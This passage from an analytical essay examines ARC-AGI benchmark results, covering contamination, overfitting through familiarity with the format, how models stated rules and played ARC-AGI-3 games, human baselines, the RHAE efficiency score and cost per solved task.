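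o3's score collapsed on ARC-AGI-2, even though the format and the core knowledge required were the same as on ARC-AGI-1. The released model scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium effort in ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, and the paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives 3.0% for medium effort. Scores that low are indistinguishable from noise. Programs built specially for the competition also scored lower, though the drop was less steep. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, puts the winning score at 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Those entrants had months to adapt their programs to the new tasks.

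The new tasks were harder as well as unfamiliar, and isolating the effect of familiarity would require tasks exactly as hard as the old ones. If a pupil passes arithmetic but fails algebra, that doesn't show the pupil memorised the arithmetic. o3's collapse is good evidence that its ability did not extend far, since it failed when rules had several interacting parts. It is much weaker evidence that o3 had been recalling anything on the first version.

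Scores fell steeply again with the move to ARC-AGI-3. In late 2025, the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, with 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A few months later, its successor, Opus 4.6, had the top score on ARC-AGI-3 with 0.50%. The two figures are on different scales because both the format and the scoring changed this time. But recordings of later models show them stuck on early levels, so wasted moves alone don't explain the low scores.

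Such an experiment is fair only for models that existed before the new version appeared. Developers of later models have seen the public tasks and know what earns a high score. GPT-6 Astra came out more than five months after ARC-AGI-3. Like the o3 preview in December 2024, it scored very high on hidden tasks of a type its developer already knew about. Testing Astra as o3 was tested on ARC-AGI-2 would mean giving it, unchanged, a new kind of test that OpenAI had never seen.

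### Overfitting through knowledge

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples in such detail that it does badly on other examples. A hidden test set detects this because memorised answers don't help on it. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a newer form of overfitting that a hidden test set does not detect.

Reasoning models can adapt what they know to tasks some distance from anything in their training. This is real progress, as the foundation says, but it also means that a developer can raise a model's score on the hidden tasks without having access to them. If the public and hidden tasks are alike, and a model has learned from a great deal of public material, every hidden task will be similar to something the model knows. Even if the rules are new, the score then shows only that the model can adapt to small differences. ARC-AGI-2 is vulnerable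 to this partly because its designers matched the public and hidden sets so closely.

The foundation's main evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. Language models receive ARC grids as rows of digits, in which each digit stands for a colour, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning contained the words "Target is Green (3)" and later referred to 6 as magenta, both of which match ARC's colour code. The model must therefore have learned the code in training and recognised the puzzles from the layout of the digits.

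This proves that the model was familiar with ARC material, but not that it remembered any hidden task, or even that knowing the colours helped. The foundation believes this sort of overfitting helps models solve ARC tasks, but says it cannot tell how much.

A simple experiment roughly measures one part of the effect. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and changed nothing else. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The digits are arbitrary labels, so a solver who had grasped the rules in terms of shapes and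 colours should have scored just as well with symbols.

The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits. That is plausible, but they call the study preliminary, and it covers only one model. Ordinary text also contains many tables of numbers and hardly any of punctuation, so language models might handle digits better even without having seen ARC tasks. And on the first version, the model kept more than four fifths of its score after the change. The swap can detect only dependence on the notation, though, because a model trained on similar rules would keep that advantage with any symbols.

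### Gaps between familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Contamination means that a model saw the test's tasks, or very similar ones, in training. A common way to check for it is to compare scores on public and hidden tasks, since a model that has seen the public tasks should do better on them. The table gives three such comparisons.

| System | Public tasks | Hidden or new tasks | Other possible reasons for the gap |
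|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, lower computing setting | 82.8% (ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation) | 75.7% (semi-private) | Easier public tasks; chance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (ARC-AGI-3 public games) | 7.8% (semi-private) | Public games easier by design |
| Eight open-weight models, average | 54.4% (ConceptARC, public since 2023) | 31.2% (new tasks on the same concepts) | New tasks may be harder |

The gap between the o3 preview's scores on the public and semi-private sets is about seven points, or four at the higher computing setting. With only 100 semi-private tasks, a rough calculation suggests that a seven-point gap would occur by chance about one time in eight, even if both sets were equally hard and equally unfamiliar. They probably weren't equally hard, since Beger and colleagues describe the public evaluation set as somewhat easier than the private tasks, and Chollet's foundation didn't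 even out the difficulty until the second version of the benchmark.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores about two fifths lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones. Even a model with no prior exposure to either set would be expected to show a gap, because the hidden games in *ARC-AGI-3* differ from the public ones by design. They share few mechanics with the public games and are significantly harder for both people and AI. If people's results fell by a similar proportion between the two sets, difficulty would be enough to explain the drop.

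The third row comes from Mondorf and colleagues, whose new tasks cover the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC, an older set of ARC-style puzzles built around ideas like "inside and outside". They say they can't rule out contamination of the older set. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. In counting tasks, for example, the older puzzles usually show the answer as a separate bar, while the new ones lay coloured stripes over the original grid, which the researchers think may be harder. The models rank similarly on both sets, which suggests that if contamination raised the scores, it didn't help a few models much more than the rest.

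The absence of a gap between public and hidden scores would not be conclusive either. Overfitting through knowledge makes both sets of tasks familiar, so it raises both scores. Comparing the scores can catch a model that has memorised particular answers, but a model trained on a million puzzles of the same general kind would pass this check easily.

This is less of a problem for ARC-AGI-3 than for its predecessors because developers have less to practise on. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more hidden games than public ones. A developer who studied the 25 public games would learn the controls and the general style, but not most of the mechanics of the hidden games. Astra's score on the semi-private games is therefore better evidence of learning unseen rules than any score on the grid puzzles, though a developer may still have built a large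 and varied collection of its own games to practise on.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Outsiders can't inspect a company's training data, so some researchers have looked instead at how models reach their answers. A model that has understood a rule should be able to state it, and the statement should mention what the puzzle is about.

Beger and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this on 480 ConceptARC problems. They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both an answer grid and the rule behind it, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. They had similar data from people, who had seen the puzzles as pictures.

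In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack, and a person's rule said so. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and delete the first two on the list. This happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude picked out the rarest colours and returned the one with the second-lowest colour number, which was the right answer even though its rule ignored position.

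On answers alone, o3 scored 75.6% and people scored 73%. But about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. Models wrote more than people did about cells, rows and values, and less about objects and shapes.

The human figure is uncertain because, for about 19% of correct grids, the rules people gave were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used a shortcut in all of those cases, the human share would rise to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, and the real figure is probably much lower, but the contrast is less secure than 27% against 7% suggests. People also had no colour numbers to distract them. The researchers reply that they are questioning whether high scores on digit grids imply humanlike abstraction, and the result is strong evidence against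 that inference whatever people would do with digits.

A model may not have used the rule it stated. To check, the group compared rules with answers and found that the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where both were wrong. The mismatch was reversed when the models worked from images. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of problems but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%, so the score understated its ability.

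A shortcut that works on one test grid often fails on the next. The new tasks by Mondorf and colleagues have ten test grids each, several times the usual number. The best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten on 93% of the tasks but all ten on just 23%. Occasional errors explain part of this drop, since a solver that understood every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. But 23% is far below that, so the model must have made errors very often or used rules that were only partly right. Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download, and the leading commercial models may be more consistent.

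In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested models' understanding of each rule with five exercises beyond the usual one. After working out a rule from the examples, a model had to write a program for it, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Someone who understands a rule, such as "red moves until it touches blue", can do all of these. Five strong models solved between 63% and 89% of the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in the usual format, but passed all five of the other exercises on only 21% to 58% of tasks. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five on between 1% and 8%.

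These drops should be discounted somewhat, because a solver with an independent 80% chance of passing each exercise would pass all five only about a third of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and no naive human participants took the same exercises. The most telling result is that models often contradicted their own rule in the other exercises even after writing a correct program for it, which is hard to explain by difficulty in finding the rule.

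However, Mondorf and colleagues found evidence that Qwen3.5-27B represented something about what the puzzles required, beyond their appearance. They examined the model's internal activity just after it had read the examples. In the middle layers, two tasks that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activity than two tasks with different operations 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure barely changed when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike. The study doesn't establish that the model used this information to produce its answers.

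### How models played the games

The ARC-AGI-3 games provide a fuller record because every move is stored with any reasoning the model gave. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs. The foundation's staff wrote out the correct strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, so the analysis focuses on why the models failed. The staff found three recurring errors.

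The most common failure was to notice what an action did without seeing what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus had seen that one action turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

Models also mistook new games for old ones, and their reasoning referred to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others. In ls20, which is about combining keys, GPT-5.5's reasoning included "it could be more like 'Breakout'", as quoted by The Decoder, and the model wasted its moves looking for a paddle and a ball. This is almost the reverse of contamination, because prior experience with old games made the model worse at a new one that resembled them only on the surface.

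The third error was to draw the wrong lesson from success. Opus cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 moves using the false theory that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't matter on that level. On the second level, where the player has to match shapes and push them, Opus kept using the theory and never recovered. A single solved level can therefore mislead an observer, just as a single correct grid can. Solving all the levels is harder with a false theory, because later levels require mechanics that a player can ignore in earlier ones.

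The causes of these failures are uncertain. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning under the normal test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself, which may have changed how it played. Some apparent failures to form a theory may also have been failures to remember one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, solved all six levels of cd82 once it could retain its earlier reasoning.

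Astra's notes are very different. ARC Prize found that Astra compressed each game into a private shorthand of objects, positions and rules. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. A note from another game records the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Other entries list which spot on the screen operates which control. These notes describe the mechanics of the game being played, without reference to Frogger, and are specific enough that a wrong note would produce visibly wrong moves.

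These examples are good evidence that Astra was working out rules as it played, and together with its success on nearly all the levels, they make recall an unlikely explanation. But ARC Prize picked them as illustrations. Nobody has yet done a study of Astra like the one Mitchell's group did of o3, which would mean collecting the rules Astra stated across many games and counting how many were right. Such a study would be hardest for the 99.9% result, because the Provider Adapter harness carries forward reasoning that OpenAI hides even from ARC Prize.

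### Whether practice on the format is cheating

A developer accused of training for the test can reasonably reply that people bring experience too. Someone playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has probably used arrow keys, solved puzzles and learned from other games to avoid touching guards. The public training tasks of ARC-AGI exist to show solvers the format and the core knowledge they need, so a company that trains on them is using them as intended. It would hardly be fairer to test a model that had never seen a grid of digits against people who have looked at pictures all their lives.

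This defence answers the charge of cheating, since OpenAI told ARC Prize about the preview's training and the training broke no rule. But the second premise concerns what a score is evidence of, and honest practice can weaken evidence as much as dishonest practice does. The strength of the evidence depends on how close the practice came to the test and why the solver had it. People's experience of games was not chosen with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, and they will bring the same general background to a new job or an unfamiliar machine, so their success is a fair sign of how they will cope elsewhere. If a developer picks the practice because of the test, success mainly shows how the model will do where someone has prepared it equally well.

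A model that needs preparation for each type of task can still be very valuable, because companies can prepare models for accountancy as well as for puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that AI can already reliably automate a type of task if the model knows enough about the field and its answers can be checked. It also says that gathering the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, specialised work. A model that needs this work for each new field will spread through the economy only as fast as people pay for the work to be done, a limit that wouldn't apply to a model that could learn an unfamiliar job unaided.

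The reply therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one people usually want to draw. The o3 preview's score shows that it could find new rules in a format it had practised, and the released model's sharp drop in score on ARC-AGI-2 shows how narrow that ability was. The case for Astra is stronger, because the hidden games were built to differ from the public ones and its notes show it working out their mechanics. How much stronger depends on what else OpenAI had trained it to play, which ARC Prize does not discuss in its account of the results.

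## Human baselines and efficiency in actions

Chollet and colleagues report that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, while Epoch AI gives the average human score as 60%. Both can be right because the two figures summarise people's results in different ways. A model that scores 80% is below human level by the first figure and above it by the second. Whether a comparison with people is fair therefore depends partly on the choice of figure, and in ARC-AGI-3 also on how the organisers convert a count of moves into a percentage.

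### Ten players, several human results

Suppose ten people play a game with a single level. Six finish it, in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 80 moves, and four give up. Every figure in this table is a correct summary of the results.

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of players who finished | 60% |
| Solved by at least two people? | Yes |
| Best player | 20 moves |
| Second-best player | 25 moves |
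| Median among those who finished | 40 moves |
| Median of all ten, ranking those who gave up last | 80 moves |

Both medians follow ARC Prize's convention of taking the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even. An agent that needs 45 moves does worse than the median finisher but better than six of the ten people who started the game.

Now suppose the same ten people play ten such games. Six people solve each game, so the panel as a whole scores 100%. But each person fails four games, so each scores only 60%. A machine that solved seven games would score higher than any of the ten people but still fall short of the "human" score of 100%.

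For the second and third versions of its test, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. The 100% figure therefore results partly from selection, and some very hard tasks will pass by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it.

### What people scored on the grid puzzles

For years there were few human scores to compare machines with. Chollet and colleagues say that two people initially tested the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%, and nobody had an official figure for a larger group.

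In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) provided the missing human baseline for the public tasks. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants received five randomly chosen tasks, with three tries at each. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one task picked at random and described the solution adequately. On average, ten to twelve people attempted each task.

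People solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the harder evaluation tasks. On the evaluation tasks, they averaged 47.8% with one try and 60.2% with two, so a comparison is only fair if the machine gets as many tries as the people did. About a third of people solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Across both sets, 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

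About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks dropped out before the end. The 64.2% average would fall to 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved it all. The researchers consider both extremes unrealistic.

LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance from competence. The average measures how online workers performed at that rate of pay, and it might have been higher if correct answers had earned more. The 790 solved tasks show competence, or what people can do in principle. Whether OpenAI's o3 preview did better than people depends on which measure is used. At its lower computing setting, it scored 82.8% on the same public evaluation tasks. The average person scored 60.2% with two tries, but 97.8% of those tasks were solved by at least one person within two tries.

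ARC Prize, the organiser of ARC-AGI-2, tested people on the benchmark in a live study in San Diego. Chollet and colleagues report 407 participants in 515 sessions of 90 minutes. Each participant worked alone at a computer and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and got 62% right. Any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so someone who looked for that long and then skipped the task was counted as having failed.

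Many of those candidate puzzles never entered the test. On the puzzles that were selected, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% counted by task. Neither figure reliably estimates human performance on the hidden tasks, because puzzles that most people found easy went into the public training set. This may be why Epoch AI's figure of 60% is lower. By any of these averages, the specialised program that scored 91.25% on the private set in December 2026 did far better than the typical participant.

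Occupation, education in mathematics and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with people's results. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. The finding does suggest that specialist knowledge helped little, though a short survey measures knowledge only crudely.

### The study behind the games

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, describes the human study for the third version. ARC Prize believes the study is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark, although LeGris and colleagues tested more than three times as many people. The number of participants is 458 in the post and 486 in the revised paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

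The participants were members of the public who came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. ARC Prize paid them between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got through about nine games each, with one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. They received the same short prompt as the models and a list of the available actions, and nobody told them that the games were meant for AI.

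ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games in this way and included 135 in the benchmark. At least two people finished each one, which is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of them. The average participant did much less well. In the results ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. On 15 of the 25, fewer than half of the players finished. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 12 finished sp80.

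| Test | Participants | Average result | Result of the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks (LeGris and colleagues) | 946, online | 60.2% with two tries, 64.2% with three | 98.8% of tasks solved by at least one person |
| ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet and colleagues; Epoch AI) | 407, in person | 60% to 75%, depending on the tasks and the method | 100% solved by at least two |
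| ARC-AGI-3, public games (ARC Prize) | 458 or 486 in the whole study, in person | 42% of plays completed | 100% solved by at least two |

The 42% probably understates what these people could have done. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed had stopped long before the time limit. Participants earned $5 for each completed game and had only 90 minutes to play, so it made sense to leave a baffling game for an easier one, an option that a model under test doesn't have. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who raced through games while barely engaging with them, but it could not exclude everyone who gave up early.

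### From moves to a percentage

The ARC-AGI-3 score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is any input that a player submits to the game. Restarting a level also counts as one, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026) explains. For each level $\ell$ that an agent completes, the score is

$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

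where $a_\ell$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h_\ell$ is the human baseline. A level that the agent does not complete scores zero.

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores (1/2)², or 25%, for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize squared the ratio because a plain ratio would give 50% to an agent that needed twice the moves, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

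The baseline is the median number of moves among first-time players who completed the level, which is 40 in the ten-player example. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra also uses the median among those who completed each level, so both the score and the analysis compare Astra with people who finished rather than with the average participant.

The sources disagree slightly about the cap. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies 1.15 to the ratio before squaring, so a level could score up to 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring page both give a maximum of 115%. *OPINE-World* (2026) gives the formula behind the official scorecards, which matches the version above. Under that formula, an agent reaches the maximum score for a level by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

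To combine the levels of a game, ARC Prize weights each by its number, so that the easy early levels count least. If the game has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right)$$

and the final result is the average over all games. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An agent that plays the first five levels brilliantly but never completes the sixth can score at most 15/21, or 71%.

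If the agent completes the sixth level slowly, efficient play on the other levels can make up for it. Suppose it earns 115% on each of the first five levels, then takes 25% more moves than the baseline on the last, for a score of 64%. The weighted average is just over 100%, which the game cap reduces to 100%. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that uses the same kind of score, notes that a fast level can offset a slow one but never an unsolved one. ARC Prize's April post is therefore not quite right that a score of 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

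### What changed in April 2026

ARC-AGI-3 launched with a much stricter baseline. The Decoder reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score on each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to the median and the 115% cap to 14 April.

ARC Prize gave two reasons. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so a baseline set by one very efficient run partly measured luck. And under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still scored below 100%.

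In the ten-player example, the change moves the baseline from 25 moves to 40. The player who took 40 moves would have scored 39% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. ARC Prize reported an overall effect of only half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is plausible for the AI models, which all scored below 1% at the time, but a system that completes most levels at about human speed could gain far more. ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the games with new versions on the same day (*Workspace Optimization*, 2026), so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

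To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. People had a time limit instead, and could use as many moves as they liked within it. The paper calls the effect of the move limit on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn no more than 4%. But the levels come in order, so an agent stopped on the second level never reaches the third. A system that was slow to grasp a game and then played it well would lose far more than 4%.

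### The average tester by the same measure

OpenAI used ARC Prize's published gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI did not show its method, and it had an interest in a low figure because its own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on those games with the settings OpenAI preferred.

The estimate is still plausible. In the ten-player example, the four fastest players score 100%, the fifth scores 64%, the sixth scores 25%, and the four who gave up score nothing. The average is 49%, and the players who gave up account for 40 of the 51 missing points. In the real games, people who gave up partway keep some credit for the levels they completed, but more than half of all plays ended before the last level. momom2, a pseudonymous forum user who criticised the scoring, made a rougher guess of 40% to 80% by reading values off the paper's charts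 with help from an AI model.

momom2 also objected that ARC Prize sets the human score at 100% by definition, without analysing how people in general perform. This is a fair criticism of the way people quote the figure. The median leaves out everyone who gave up, and the people who reach the last levels are usually the better players, so the baseline becomes harder to match as the game goes on. It also becomes less reliable. Only two players finished the last level of sp80, so the slower of those two sets its baseline, and that one level carries 29% of the game's weight.

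This bias strengthens a score near 100%, because the system has matched people who succeeded where many others failed. But it understates how a system in the middle of the scale compares with people. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is far below the human score of 100%, but only about ten points below the average tester's score. Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness may well be above the average person's score, since people presumably do worse on the hidden games than on the public ones. Nobody outside ARC Prize can check this, because the published replays cover only the public games.

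Other game benchmarks define the human baseline differently. *VISTA* (2026) describes AI GameStore, for which researchers recruited 106 people online. Its human reference of 100 is the median among everyone who played, including those who didn't finish. *Game2Player* (2026) reports the first attempts of all its participants, who completed 51.8% of the tasks even though they had read instructions. Reaching "human level" therefore means something different on each of these benchmarks.

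### How the studies measure up to published standards

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, using the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools for both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, but much of it applies to any human baseline. Under the standard, evaluators should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how the human test differed from the AI's. Evaluators should also justify their choice of human statistic if it is neither the average nor the statistic they use for the model.

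ARC Prize reports its human testing well. It states what players were paid, the time limits, what counted as an attempt and why some sessions were excluded, and anyone can replay the public games move by move. It also explains that it uses the median to make the baseline less sensitive to luck and to exceptional players. That is a good reason to use the median rather than the best or second-best player's result, but not to leave out players who gave up.

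The samples are weaker, because none of these studies comes close to a representative sample of adults. ARC Prize itself calls each game's panel small and uncontrolled, and participants had to get to a test centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. LeGris and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 77 online, but from a pool who already did small jobs on the internet. A different sample could change the averages by an unknown amount, though it would matter less to the claim that people can solve the tasks at all.

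Conditions also differed in ways that could favour either side. People saw the games on a screen, while the models received each frame as text. The models could carry written notes from one move to the next, while people had no scratch pad.

### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize reports that Astra, run at maximum reasoning effort with OpenAI's own memory features, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This run scored 98.6%. The better-known score of 99.9% came from a run at a lower effort setting, for which ARC Prize does not compare the number of actions with the human baseline.

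Before the launch, ARC Prize expected efficiency in actions to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that finished a game would need far more exploration than a person. This held for programs that try moves more or less blindly, but not for leading models. They tend either to fail at a game or to work out how it functions, and ARC Prize found that once they have worked it out, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

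A much weaker agent shows the same pattern. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes search programs to plan its moves. On the public games, it cleared 143 of 183 levels. It used 77% as many moves as the human baseline on a typical cleared level, but scored only 59.4% overall, largely because it never finished the other 40 levels. The 77% also reflects survivorship bias because it excludes the levels the agent failed, just as the human baseline excludes people who gave up. Astra completed nearly everything, so such omissions have little effect on its average.

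The cap on the squared score hides how far ahead Astra was. A level completed in half the baseline's moves would earn 400% without the cap, but it earns 115% with it. RHAE can show that a system has reached the level of the median finisher, but it can hardly distinguish two systems that have both passed that level. *Witness* avoids part of this problem by also reporting uncapped scores and comparing each agent's move count with the smallest number possible.

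### What a count of moves leaves out

If moves measure experience of the game, fewer moves should mean faster learning. *ARC-AGI-3* also proposes the number of moves as a single measure of data, time, computation and risk. This is reasonable for data and risk, since a player who makes fewer moves sees fewer situations and has fewer chances to lose. But reasoning steps, tool calls and internal retries do not count as moves, so a system can make fewer moves by using more time and computation between them.

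This scoring penalizes brute force only when the agent tries moves in the game itself. An agent that has worked out the rules can build its own copy of the game, test a million sequences of moves there and play only the best one. Astra did something like this when ARC Prize let it run code. ARC Prize advises against comparing that trial with its human results, because the participants couldn't run code. Even without code, models in the main test could reason at length before each move.

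However, long deliberation may not explain much of Astra's advantage. With reasoning effort set to "none" and OpenAI's memory features on, it scored 96.7%, which requires completing nearly every level at close to human efficiency. This setting does not rule out thinking between moves, because Astra could still have reasoned in its visible replies.

Fewer moves do not always mean faster learning, because a player needs moves both to discover the rules and to carry out a plan. A person may know a maze's rules and still take a roundabout route, because it is hard to hold the whole board in mind. A model that computes the shortest route will use fewer moves even if it took just as long to learn the rules. ARC Prize's records of the shortest known solutions could help separate the moves spent learning from those spent carrying out a plan, but its figures for Astra combine them.

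People had little reason to save moves. The prompt told them to win, their bonus depended on how many games they completed, and the session lasted 90 minutes. Pressing a key to see what it does takes a second, and working it out beforehand may take much longer, so a participant who wanted the money would press the key. People can slow down when a task calls for it. LeGris and colleagues added up the longer pauses between people's clicks on puzzles they went on to solve, and found an average of 1 minute 37 seconds per try on the evaluation tasks and 1 minute 6 seconds on the easier training tasks.

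Some of Astra's 51.7% advantage may therefore exist because participants had little reason to save moves. Researchers could test efficiency more fairly by telling people that every move counts, paying them for each one they save, and letting them take notes and think for as long as they like. The human baseline would probably fall, perhaps by a lot, and Astra might or might not remain below it.

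## Cost per solved task

Two systems can make the same moves in a game, or give the same answer to a grid puzzle, after very different amounts of computation. ARC Prize tries to capture this difference by publishing what each run cost. The cost matters to the argument's fourth premise, that the resources spent do not explain the result away.

### Buying a high score

Suppose a program has a 1% chance of finding a puzzle's rule on each independent try. With 100 tries, it finds the rule 63% of the time. With 500 tries, it finds the rule more than 99% of the time, because the chance of missing on all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%.

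The program also has to recognise the right rule, which is usually easy on the grid puzzles. It runs each candidate rule on the example pairs and discards any that produces a wrong output. It applies only the rules that pass to the test grid, so the limit of two answers matters little. Paying for 500 tries instead of one can raise the program's score without making it any better at puzzles, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell how many tries it took.

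An early version of ARC-AGI-3 also left room for brute-force search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview contest, which ranked agents by levels completed and counted actions only to break ties. A run could last eight hours at ten steps a second, shared across three private games, so an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. With that many steps, it could try almost everything. The finished benchmark removes this opportunity by scoring how efficiently agents use actions. Any remaining search happens between moves and would show up only in the bill or the computing records.

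ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and lists only systems that cost $10,000 or less to run.

### What "cost" can mean

At least five different resources go by the name of cost.

| Resource | What it counts in a test | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Examples seen or moves made | General ability, under Chollet's 2019 definition |
| Computation | Calculations performed, often estimated from tokens | How much search the system needed |
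| Energy | Electricity, or food in a person's case | The physical efficiency of machines and brains |
| Time | Minutes until the answer arrives | Use, where somebody is waiting |
| Money | The price the developer charges | Use, where somebody could do the work another way |

Tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, are a rough measure of computation and a worse measure of cost. Two runs with the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts because some kinds of token are priced higher than others. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of a model called Kimi K3 on programming tasks. At low reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers, 89.9% of the tokens were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and could reuse at a discount. This cached input made up only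 26.8% of the bill, while the model's output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the bill.

Time per task also rises more slowly than computation. The o3 preview used about 170 times as many tokens at its higher setting as at its lower one, but took only about eleven times as long per task, presumably because many attempts can run in parallel.

Experience and computation bear most directly on general ability. A system that needs very few examples has learned efficiently in Chollet's sense, and one that needs to try very few candidate rules is good at identifying the likely ones. Money matters mainly to someone deciding whether to use the system, and it is the only one of the five that can change after the run.

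### The o3 preview's bill

OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test the o3 preview at two settings, one with 6 samples per task and one with 1,024, where a sample is one complete attempt at the task. ARC Prize reports the tokens used, the total cost and the time for both runs on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Dividing the total cost of a run by the number of tasks it solved gives the cost per solved task.

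| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Cost per task | $27 | $4,560 |
| Cost per solved task | $35 | $5,200 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The last two costs for the higher setting look bad enough, but they are averages, and most of the tasks behind them were also within reach of the lower setting. The extra money bought only 11.8 more solved tasks:

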